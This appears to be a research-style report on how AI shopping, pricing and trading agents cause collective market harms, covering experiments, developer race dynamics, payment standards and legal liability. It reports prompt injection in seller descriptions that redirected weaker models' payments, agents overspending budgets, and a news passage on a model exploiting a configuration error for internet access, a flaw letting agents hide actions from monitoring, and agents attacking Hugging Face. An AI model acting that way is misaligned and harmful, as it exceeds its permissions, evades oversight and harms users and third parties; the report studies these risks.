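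All the models favoured the first offer they received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that replies first, but in one of their tests the ratio was only 4.5, with GPT-4.1 choosing the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some tests.

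A customer loses nothing by taking the first offer if the others are no better. People also take first offers, and it saves them time. The collective harm depends on how businesses respond.

Suppose two restaurants each sell 500 meals a day to AI agents for $12 a meal. Each meal costs $7 to make, so each restaurant makes a daily profit of $2,500. Each restaurant is first to reply half the time, and 80% of agents accept the first offer, while the other 20% compare prices. If one restaurant cuts its price, it wins all the agents that compare and sells 600 meals, so the cut raises its profit only if it is 83 cents or less. If all agents compared prices, the restaurant would sell 1,000 meals, and any cut smaller than $2.50 would raise its profit.

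A restaurant can earn much more by replying faster. If it always answers first, it sells 900 meals at full price instead of 500 and earns $4,500. Its rival then buys equally fast software, much as trading firms buy faster links, and both return to selling 500 meals, now with higher costs. Agents that compare offers keep prices down for all customers, including those whose agents don't compare, so each agent that stops comparing slightly harms other customers.

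#### Longer lists, worse purchases

AI agents can do worse when given more options, even though they could ignore the bad ones. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result may not reflect the model's best performance.

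Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on a long list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but didn't get better results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a long list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, so that replies fill up the agents' working memory and a poor offer is more likely to arrive early and be accepted. If so, the two failures reinforce each other.

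Better search would fix this for a single customer, but the problem is harder to solve for a whole marketplace. A short list of businesses protects agents that choose carelessly, but it also gives more power to whoever decides which businesses are listed.

### Stronger and weaker bargainers

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over real cars, electronics and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The buyer knew the retail price and its own budget, while the seller knew the retail price and an estimate of the wholesale cost. They could exchange offers for up to 30 rounds.

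To measure the cost of having a weaker agent, the researchers compared 39 products on which every chosen pair had reached a deal. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. A weak buyer facing a strong seller paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer would have. A weak seller received 7% to 14% less than a strong one would have, or 9.5% less on average.

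These percentages are measured against the sale price, so sellers lose a larger share of their profit. If a dealer bought a car for $25,000 and would normally sell it for $28,000, a price 9.5% lower would be $25,340, leaving $340 of the $3,000 profit. However, the average deal was worth over $1.4 million because the products included houses, so these averages are a poor guide to deals on cheap products such as headphones.

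Buying agents also got worse deals when they had more money. With a generous budget, they tended to accept any price below the limit, despite instructions to get the lowest price possible. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the least favourable budget than at the most favourable one. Some of the weaker models told the seller their budget and then paid more than the listed retail price.

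#### Anthropic's trial with real goods

NDTV's *Anthropic Ran Strange AI Marketplace With Agents Buying and Selling* reported that in December 2025 Anthropic set up a marketplace for 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each of them $100 to spend. Claude agents wrote the listings, made offers and bargained over the employees' belongings. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, nobody approved a deal or gave an agent further instructions once trading began.

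According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, the agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, or around $22 each. The goods included a snowboard, a folding bicycle and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, and the employees handed them over afterwards.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, but only one determined who got what. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or Haiku 4.5, a less capable model. Enterprise DNA, a training company, reports that Opus did better across the 161 items that sold in at least two versions. It puts the advantage for sellers at $2.68 per item, which is about an eighth of the average deal.

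The participants didn't know which model represented them until the experiment was over. Someone with a weak agent sees only the price it got, not the price a better agent would have got. A customer will therefore probably never notice paying $3 too much for a bicycle, whereas they could complain if it were broken.

The trial was friendlier than most markets because the traders were colleagues and the sums were small. The company that ran it also compared only two models, both its own. Still, the trial is some evidence that the gap between strong and weak agents also exists outside simulated bargaining.

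#### When unequal bargaining harms everyone

A bad bargain only transfers money from one side to the other, but it still matters if the same people keep losing. Zhu and colleagues give the example of shoppers whose small models run on their phones and bargain with large companies that rent the best models available. A shopper who spends $10,000 a year through such an agent and pays 2% too much loses $200.

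Attempts to avoid that loss can draw buyers and sellers into the same kind of arms race as trading firms. If both sides of a bargain pay for equally good upgrades, the price stays about the same, and the only winner is the company that rents out the agents. (A better agent might also find deals that a weaker one would miss, which would be a real gain for both.)

Scarce goods create another inequality. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that agents with wealthy owners might repeatedly take scarce resources such as appointment slots. Nobody has measured this in a real market, but an agent that checks a clinic's calendar every few seconds would have an advantage over a person who phones in the morning.

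### Spending without permission

Zhu and colleagues told buyers' agents to reject any deal above their budget. Qwen2.5-7B broke this rule in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, but most of the other models did so in less than 3%. All the breaches occurred when the budget was below the retail price, so customers with the smallest budgets were most at risk. Sellers' agents sometimes accepted less than the wholesale cost.

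These are ordinary faults, not collective harms. A payment system can prevent many of them by refusing any payment above the limit. AI and payment companies are competing to set the standards for such controls, as the next section explains.

An agent can stay within its spending limit and still make a purchase it shouldn't have made. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) divides a purchase into five steps: recommend, shortlist, add to the cart, go to the checkout and pay. In the tests, the agent has instructions to finish the purchase and not to bother the customer. One safeguard uses a second, cheaper model that reads only the customer's stated concern and the product information. If this model decides that the information doesn't justify a purchase, the agent has to ask for confirmation.

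The second model isn't given the instruction to complete the purchase, so that instruction can't influence its verdict. This is a sensible design, although two models can still make the same mistake about what a customer wants. Too many approval requests are also a problem, because people who get twenty a day will start approving them without reading them.

### Fake reviews, credentials and identities

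Agents depend on information from sellers that they often can't check. Bansal and colleagues tested five kinds of manipulation in business descriptions: false credentials, made-up reviews, scare stories about competitors, and a mild and a strong form of prompt injection. Prompt injection hides instructions to the buyer's agent in text it is supposed to read only as information.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although the strong form of prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much easier to fool, and prompt injection often led them to send all of their payments to the dishonest business. False credentials and invented popularity also increased the two smaller models' payments to that business.

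The collective harm is a loss of trust, as with fraudulent telephone calls. When agents stop relying on credentials because many are false, a restaurant with a real award no longer benefits from it.

Fake identities make false reputations easy to build. The number of accounts on a site can be a poor guide to the number of people behind them. The security company Wiz reported that the 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents per person. Wiz also found that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a simple script.

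Suppose 100 real customers give a product an average of 4.2 stars, and one person's 88 agents each give it five. The average rises to almost 4.6. In the experiment with the mock shop, a rise of only 0.1 increased a product's share with GPT-4.1 from 10% to 20%. The other models were less sensitive to ratings, but the fraudulent reviews would have increased the product's share with all of them too.

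Agents that write reviews can also influence one another. Lee and colleagues cite research in which language models with low confidence in their own answers switched to the answers of confident peers. A few fake reviewers might therefore persuade honest agents to repeat their opinion. The claim would then be hard to trace to the fake reviewers, because the honest agents' reviews come from accounts with real owners.

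No single shopper or seller can prevent these failures. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between organisations that share a set of rules and open environments with no central authority. A marketplace can require sellers to prove who they are and remove those that cheat. On the open internet, a buyer's agent may deal with a seller that no one has checked and that can later return under another name.

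### The case for shopping agents

A fair assessment of agents includes a comparison with human shoppers, who also favour products near the top of the page, trust a shop's endorsements and buy from the first place that seems good enough. Allouah and colleagues did not test people in their mock shop, so their results don't show whether agents choose better or worse than people. They note that the agents' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers.

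An agent can message ten restaurants for very little money to find out which has live music, free parking and the right kind of taco, while few people would have time to telephone them all. In the Magentic Marketplace, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search gave them the three most suitable businesses. Even with ordinary search, the leading companies' models did better than a method that picked the cheapest business with the right menu, without information about parking or music.

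Agents could also have the opposite effect in the two-restaurant example. If only 20% of human customers compare prices and agents raise that share to 60%, the largest price cut worth making rises from 83 cents to nearly $1.90, which would also benefit customers without agents. Agents therefore help or harm other shoppers depending on whether they compare more or fewer offers than the people they replace, and no experiment here has measured that.

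Sellers and buyers may both gain from a better match. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI shopping assistants on the seller's side increased sales and reduced returns. Fewer returns suggest that customers got what they wanted and weren't just persuaded to buy. Participants in Anthropic's trial were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*.

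Agents could make scarce goods easier to allocate. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a simulation by Aldridge in which shopping agents compete for ten pairs of headphones. Random assignment left 50.3% of the agents worse off than their fallback option, while a mechanism based on their reported preferences reduced this to 15.6%. This result assumes that agents report their preferences truthfully, but an agent that wants the best pair has a reason to exaggerate.

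### Which failures newer models have fixed

Simple mistakes have become rarer. In one study, when one product was 1% cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o about 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 missed small price differences about 9% of the time. The newest models in the study almost always obeyed instructions about budget, colour and brand. Findings about overspending by GPT-3.5 are therefore a poor guide to current products, unless a company uses a small, old model to save money.

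The models had more trouble with small differences in quality. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical alternatives, GPT-4o failed to choose it 71.7% of the time, GPT-4.1 about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4 about 29%. Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is older than GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never failed.

The preference for certain positions has lasted longer. In a later poster, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, from the same team, again reported position effects that differed between models, this time Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. A result from the Magentic Marketplace seems to conflict with the mock shop findings, because GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference there for businesses listed first. But those agents used the list only to decide whom to contact, while the agents in the mock shop chose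 a product directly from the page. The bias seems to occur when the agent makes its final choice, which in the Magentic Marketplace was when an offer arrived.

Models that are better at resisting manipulation are not necessarily less likely to take the first offer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to deceive, but it was also among the models that took the first offer every time in some tests. Such a model may protect honest businesses from competitors' lies, but it does not give them more time to make a good offer.

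Better models can't remove the disadvantage of having a weaker agent, because it depends on the gap in ability between the two sides' agents. Haiku 4.5 is far more capable than GPT-3.5, but it still got worse terms than Opus 4.5. The newest models in these experiments date from late 2025, and *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* cites two 2026 preprints that have extended the tests of shopping behaviour to seven and eight models. So far, the failures that have faded are mostly those that hurt a single customer, while those that reward sellers for position, speed or a better bargaining agent have been more persistent.

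## How competition among AI developers affects these risks

A handful of companies supply the language models inside most new shopping, pricing and trading agents, and they compete to release better ones. Race dynamics are the pressure on these companies to release sooner, or to spend less on safety, because a rival may do so first. A race can make collective harms worse because it affects how developers test their agents and what they design them to do. These harms can also occur without a race, as in the flash crash, which happened years before language models could trade.

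### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) sets out the best-known model of an AI race, in which teams compete to be the first to build a very powerful AI.

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses its precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
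- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, runs from 0 to 1.

A large µ means that skill matters more than skipping precautions. Each team picks the precautions that serve it best, given what the other teams pick.

Suppose µ is 2, enmity is 1, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing. Five teams start with full precautions, and one of them cuts its safety level *s* from 1 to 0.99. This raises its chance of winning, and so its expected payoff, by 0.005 (0.01 ÷ 2). The cut also creates a 1% risk of disaster if the team wins. Since the team wins a fifth of the time, that risk lowers its expected payoff by 0.002. The team gains more than it loses, and the other four teams have the same reason to make the cut.

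As precautions fall, winning becomes worth less, because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. At *s* = 0.4, another cut would gain a team 0.005 × 0.4, or 0.002, and lose it the same amount, so the teams stop there, with a 60% risk of disaster. With two teams, each wins half the time, so the first cut would gain and lose 0.005, and both keep full precautions. In general, teams in this position settle at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at *s* = 1 if µ/(*en*) is greater than 1.

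The table uses the model's formulas, with µ at 2, to give the risk of disaster for different levels of knowledge.

| | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

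Surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capability. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. With enmity 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes precautions of only 0.3. At that level, the second team could overtake it only by dropping its own precautions to zero, which would make a disaster certain. AI developers publish test scores and sell their models to anyone, including rivals, so the real race probably resembles the last column most.

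More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut their precautions and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Two recent models suggest that the outcome can also depend on what competitors expect of each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two teams that both play safe get 59 points each. A team that skips safety gets 121.6 against a safe opponent and 68 against an unsafe one, but it risks losing everything. If that risk is 60%, skipping safety against a safe opponent is worth about 49 points on average, less than the 59 from playing safe. Against an unsafe opponent, skipping safety is worth about 27, while playing safe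 earns only 5.4. Each team therefore does best by matching the other, so it is stable for both to play safe or for both to skip safety. This holds for any risk between about 52% and 92%. Below that range, only the unsafe outcome is stable, and above it only the safe one.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result for two firms that can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to a full race. When the hazard is low, they race. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back together. Patience and faster progress on safety both favour holding back, but a race remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology.

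### Where the race model fits markets badly

Several developers can sell agents at once and earn money every month, so their competition has no single winner or end point. The harm is also partial and repeated. For example, a wave of unnecessary restaurant bookings does limited damage, and developers can learn from it before the next one.

The more serious mismatch is in who gets hurt. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the winner loses everything in a disaster, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. But when agents jam an insurer's phone lines or push up the price of petrol, much of the harm falls on people who never bought anything from the developer, so the developer has less reason to prevent it.

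Suppose that in the two-team example the winner bears only half of the loss it causes, and outsiders bear the rest. A team that cuts *s* from 1 to 0.99 still gains 0.005 but now loses only 0.0025. Winning also keeps at least half its value however careless the team has been, so both teams benefit from further cuts until they take no precautions at all, whereas they were perfectly safe when they bore the whole loss. In the two-firm model, a low hazard also leads to a race, and market harms are a low hazard for the developer.

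The model also assumes that each team can achieve safety alone. But an agent can pass every test of its own behaviour and still join others in overbooking a courier. A developer's extra precautions help only if they include tests of how its agents behave among other agents.

### Little time to test agents together

Those tests take longer than tests of a single agent. Suppose six developers each sell two models. Their twelve models form 66 pairs and 495 groups of four. Lee's pricing experiment used 20 runs for each mix of sellers, so testing every group of four the same way would take 9,900 simulated markets for one prompt and one product. If each model is replaced after three months, a new one appears about once a week and adds 165 groups of four to test.

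A developer could test a sample of model mixes but would need to choose them carefully, because some mixes in Lee's experiment produced far higher profits than others. A test with only the developer's own models could miss the worst mixes.

Reid and colleagues identify evaluating several agents together as one of the gaps in current methods. They warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. They also note that people often measure whether an agent can succeed at all, although many uses require it to succeed consistently.

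Some testing therefore happens after release. In November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets agents pay for purchases. OpenAI first offered it to US Pro subscribers to learn from real use, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. A small launch is a sensible way to find faults in single purchases, but it is less useful for finding collective harms, which may appear only when millions of people use the same kind of agent.

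No one knows how much testing developers skip because of competition. Developers who delay a release risk falling behind, and tests with rivals' agents are slow and mostly protect people other than the developer, so they are an obvious step to skip.

### Agents that win for their customers

A customer can see whether an agent got a good price, but not whether it made the market slightly worse for everyone else. In Anthropic's office marketplace, sellers with the stronger model earned more. That gives customers a reason to pay for the stronger model, but they have no similar reason to pay for one that holds back to avoid harming others in the market.

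Training can reinforce this. According to Reid and colleagues, today's agents owe much of their ability to training on tasks whose results software can check, such as whether a computer program works. They progress more slowly where nobody can quickly verify the result. A developer can check within seconds what price an agent negotiated, but the agent's effect on other buyers may take months to appear and may be hard to separate from many other influences.

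In the courier example, a developer that trained its agents not to overbook would benefit its customers only if it supplied more than three-quarters of the market. Suppose there are a hundred shops. Each shop gains 3 from overbooking, and every overbooking adds 4 to costs that all the shops share. If a developer supplies the agents for *k* of the shops and they all stop overbooking, each of its customers loses 3 and saves 4*k*/100, which is a net gain only when *k* is above 75.

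Even then, the developer would struggle to keep its customers, because any one of them could gain 2.96 by switching to a rival's overbooking agent. A developer without rivals could impose restraint on everyone, but it could also charge everyone high prices, so competition authorities would not welcome a monopoly as a solution.

### Rival standards for payments and shopping

Agents need common technical rules, called protocols, to order and pay for goods. After OpenAI and the payments company Stripe announced their Agentic Commerce Protocol in 2025, Google released its rival Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026. The Stack's *Walmart, Target join Google to launch ecommerce standard for AI shopping* reports that Google's partners included Shopify, whose software runs many online shops and which OpenAI had also promised to connect. Google's own account, *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta,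 2026), lists Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart as other partners and says that more than 20 companies endorsed the protocol.

The card networks also have their own products. Mastercard's Agent Pay verifies that a buyer has authorised an agent, and Verifiable Intent records what the buyer wanted. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026), Mastercard's chief executive called the current system a patchwork and said the volume of agents' purchases was not yet significant. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) concluded in October that probably no single protocol would win.

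Fragmentation can weaken safeguards. If four agent platforms connect separately to five payment systems, engineers have to build and check 20 connections. With a common standard they need only nine, one for each platform and payment system. A spending limit that one system enforces may also not cover spending in another, so an agent that can use both could spend up to the limit twice.

Lock-in is the opposite danger. Once thousands of shops have built their checkouts around one protocol, changing it is expensive, so any safeguard its designers left out may not be added later.

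The rivals are also cooperating, which makes both dangers smaller. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group known for replacing passwords with passkeys, began work on shared standards for agents. The standards are meant to let a shop confirm that an agent represents an authenticated user and is acting within that user's instructions. Google contributed its payments protocol and Mastercard its Verifiable Intent. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the group on agents' identity, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the one on payments.

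OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a similar mixture of rivalry and cooperation. OpenAI built the wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The user reviews the items and the total, then approves each payment with a check such as a fingerprint scan. Five days after OpenAI's announcement, Visa announced that more than 140 companies had joined its programme to test whether shops and payment firms can recognise and process agents' purchases.

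Most of these safeguards concern whether one agent had permission for one purchase, so they would not stop 10,000 authorised agents from ordering the same product in the same minute. But proof of identity makes collective safeguards possible. A restaurant can limit each customer to one table only if it knows which agents belong to the same customer, and a review site that could link 88 agents to one owner could count their reviews as one.

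OpenAI's approval step also limits collective harm indirectly, since someone who has to scan a fingerprint for every purchase can't make thousands of purchases in an hour. OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, product type or time. The first company to remove this step will have a more convenient product, so its rivals will feel pressure to follow.

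### A few winning suppliers

Competition among AI developers often leaves a few large winners, so many agents end up running on the same model and are more likely to herd. OpenAI says that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

Payments could become another shared point of failure. Mastercard wants to give merchants a single interface for agents' payments, which would save each shop a lot of work. OpenAI is working with four fraud-prevention companies because their systems may mistake agents' purchases for fraud. If one of those companies served a quarter of all shops and a software update made its system reject agents' purchases, the agents would all turn to the remaining shops at once, even if each ran on a different model.

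The businesses that use agents also compete with each other. A shop may buy a pricing agent because the shop next door has one, and a trading firm may adopt agents to keep up with its competitors. These pressures would exist even if a single company sold every agent and had no reason to hurry. Slower releases would give developers more time for tests, but would not stop shops from adopting the agents already on sale.

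### Arguments for letting developers compete

Competition among developers can keep their models different. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, because a race with fewer teams is usually safer. But a merger could put more of a market's agents on the same model, so advice for a race to build one dangerous machine may be poorly suited to financial markets.

The evidence that diversity among providers reduces these risks is mixed, though. In Kohli's simulation, having more providers limited the damage from one provider's mistake but not from ordinary market falls. Ross and So's AI traders also became more alike as their models improved, so rival providers can end up with similar products even if they never merge.

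Another argument is that buyers pay for reliability, so unsafe developers lose customers. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes this possibility in a race with many rounds. Teams earn income in each round in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe team earns nothing if customers find out. Suppose there are five teams and skipping safety doubles a team's speed. If only one team skips safety and customers don't find out, it gets one-third of the income, compared with one-fifth if it plays safe. Leaving aside the cost of the safety work, skipping safety earns that team more on average if customers find out less than 40% of the time.

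Developers' concern for their reputations protects their customers better than it protects everyone else. Developers can compete by avoiding faults that customers notice, such as an agent buying the wrong headphones. OpenAI advertises the security of its wallet, and UK financial firms have been wary of using unpredictable AI in core decisions, which both suggest that customers value reliability. Customers are much less likely to discover that an agent helped to raise everyone's delivery fees, and those who did might still want the agent.

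Slower releases would also leave some people with worse agents for longer, because newer models resist fake reviews and follow budgets better than old ones. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, objects that required audits and assessments would be fixed costs that large laboratories can afford but small firms can't, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column. If he is right, some safety rules would reduce the number of suppliers and worsen monoculture.

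These are good reasons to avoid a general delay. They are weaker reasons to skip a short test of how a new agent interacts with its main competitors, especially for products such as payment tools that could reach hundreds of millions of people within months.

### Pauses, pledges and the White House accord

Developers say competition stops them from slowing down. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind said the same day that they agreed.

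Antitrust law can make it hard for AI developers to coordinate. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the companies on 18 September. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down alone, but argue that a joint slowdown breaks antitrust law and reduces the value of their subscriptions. Amodei had foreseen this problem and written that it would help if the government mediated talks among developers or at least made them possible. OpenAI had meanwhile been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*.

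Some companies have also paused on their own. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after the company tightened security. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes.

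In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since then, and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The attack was not a clear example of collective harm, because nobody intended the agents to break in.

Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks and postponed some releases. This shows that developers can hold back even while competing. OpenAI also paused, but it did so after a failure inside its own systems, where it had a lot to lose. Its pause is therefore weak evidence that developers would also slow down to protect strangers from crowded phone lines or higher prices.

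The main joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary promises. Each company agrees to monitor its models, assign an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the work. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common auditor or testing method.

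Progress since October has been mostly administrative. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the six companies agreed to appoint the internal teams and auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by that date. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

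Amodei proposed stronger measures in his November essay. He wants Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators who work inside AI companies. Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. On the same day, OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. No new laws had followed Amodei's first essay in the eleven weeks since he published it.

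None of these measures directly addresses how different companies' agents behave together. The accord comes closest, with a promise that models will not enter technical systems in unintended ways. That protects other firms from an agent that breaks into their systems, but it doesn't cover one that overbooks a courier or copies a rival's price, because neither requires a break-in. Amodei's waiting period might free up time for joint tests, but it is meant to slow development of the next model, and a company could sell the current one in the meantime.

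The companies that signed the accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could add tests in which agents from several developers trade in one simulated market. An auditor who sees only one company's agents can't run such a test, so the companies would have to give a common tester access to their agents before release. As rivals, they have reason to resist this because it could reveal what each is about to sell.

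## Legal responsibility for harm that nobody intended

Voluntary commitments by AI developers don't help someone who has already lost money because of other people's agents. That person can sue, but usually has to prove that a particular defendant intended the harm or was careless, and that the defendant's conduct caused the loss. This is hard when every agent worked as its owner wanted.

### Why fault is hard to place

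Suppose a hundred firms each run an agent that sells shares when prices fall. One morning all hundred sell, and the crash costs outsiders £500 million. Sound companies can't raise money, for example. The damage grows with the square of the number of agents that sell, so a single agent would have done £50,000 of damage, and 99 would have done £490.05 million.

No firm wanted a crash, so none had the intent that fraud and most serious crimes require. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) warns that agents can together produce unlawful results that nobody programmed. He distinguishes between crimes, breaches of other rules, and "deviant" behaviour, which departs from what people expect but may be legal. Under these categories, a hundred lawful sales at a bad moment are at most deviant.

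Each party also has only part of the information needed to foresee the harm. Each firm knows its own selling rule but not those of the other 99. The company that supplied the model doesn't know what loss limits its customers set, and the exchange sees every order but doesn't know the reason for it.

Even the question of how much damage one firm caused has several answers.

| Measure of one firm's part | Per firm | All 100 firms |
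|---|---|---|
| Damage its agent would have done alone | £50,000 | £5 million |
| Equal share of the damage | £5 million | £500 million |
| Damage avoided if only its agent had stayed out | £9.95 million | £995 million |

Courts usually ask what would have happened without the defendant's act, as in the last row. If they applied this test to every firm, the firms would together pay almost twice the damage. But if the crash were all-or-nothing and happened whenever at least 80 agents sold, the same test would clear everyone, because the other 99 would have caused it anyway. Courts make exceptions for overlapping causes, but they developed these exceptions mostly for cases with a few defendants, such as when two fires merge and burn down a house.

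### Trading programs in Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is probably the best-known judgment on contracts that programs make with each other. The case began with a forgotten software update:

1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, changed some passwords but neglected to update its own quoting program. That program made about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades. It could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin.
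2. Over the next six days, the old orders ran down.
3. On 19 April the exchange's software used the few remaining orders to value the positions of two customers who had borrowed ether. It calculated that they might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.
4. B2C2, a trading firm, had a program that normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. When there were too few, it fell back on a price of 10 bitcoin per ether, which its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set in advance.
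5. The programs made 13 trades at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate of 0.04.

B2C2 received about 3,090 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. The two customers didn't have that much bitcoin, so their balances went below zero. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued, because the exchange's terms described a completed order as irreversible.

The quoting program's failure was an ordinary fault. But the extreme trades would not have happened without both the forced purchases and the fallback price, which worked as designed.

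#### Whose knowledge counted

Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known about the mistake and acted unconscionably. Nobody at either firm knew about these trades while they were happening, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

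Four of the five judges decided that the programmer's knowledge was what counted. The trading programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so Boonen's reasons for choosing the fallback price explained why B2C2's program offered it. The majority considered what he knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. If only his knowledge when writing it counted, a firm could discover a trading partner's error, leave its program running to profit from it, and claim it had known nothing when it wrote the code.

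B2C2 could have lost the case if Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and had set out to exploit this. The evidence suggested otherwise. He had reduced the fallback price to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He wanted the program to keep running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he thought a trade at that price was unlikely. He had not considered customers whose positions the exchange might forcibly close.

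The majority also found that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades. The trades were therefore valid, and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them. (B2C2 lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it.)

#### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning what had happened. B2C2 had more or less given its answer the next morning, when it emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, because B2C2 recognised the error immediately and nobody had suggested that a reversal would harm B2C2 or anyone else. He did not think Quoine's carelessness should decide the case, since a mouse eating a cable could have caused the same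 breakdown.

The majority thought the email helped B2C2, because a person who had planned to exploit such an error would probably not have reported it. They also argued that firms that let programs trade for them give up the chance to review each deal before it becomes binding.

The majority's rule makes completed trades more certain, which matters to anyone who later buys the same bitcoin. But it also makes a programmer who has thought carefully about rare market conditions easier to blame than one who hasn't. The "should have known" test only partly corrects this weakness, because it also requires unconscionable conduct.

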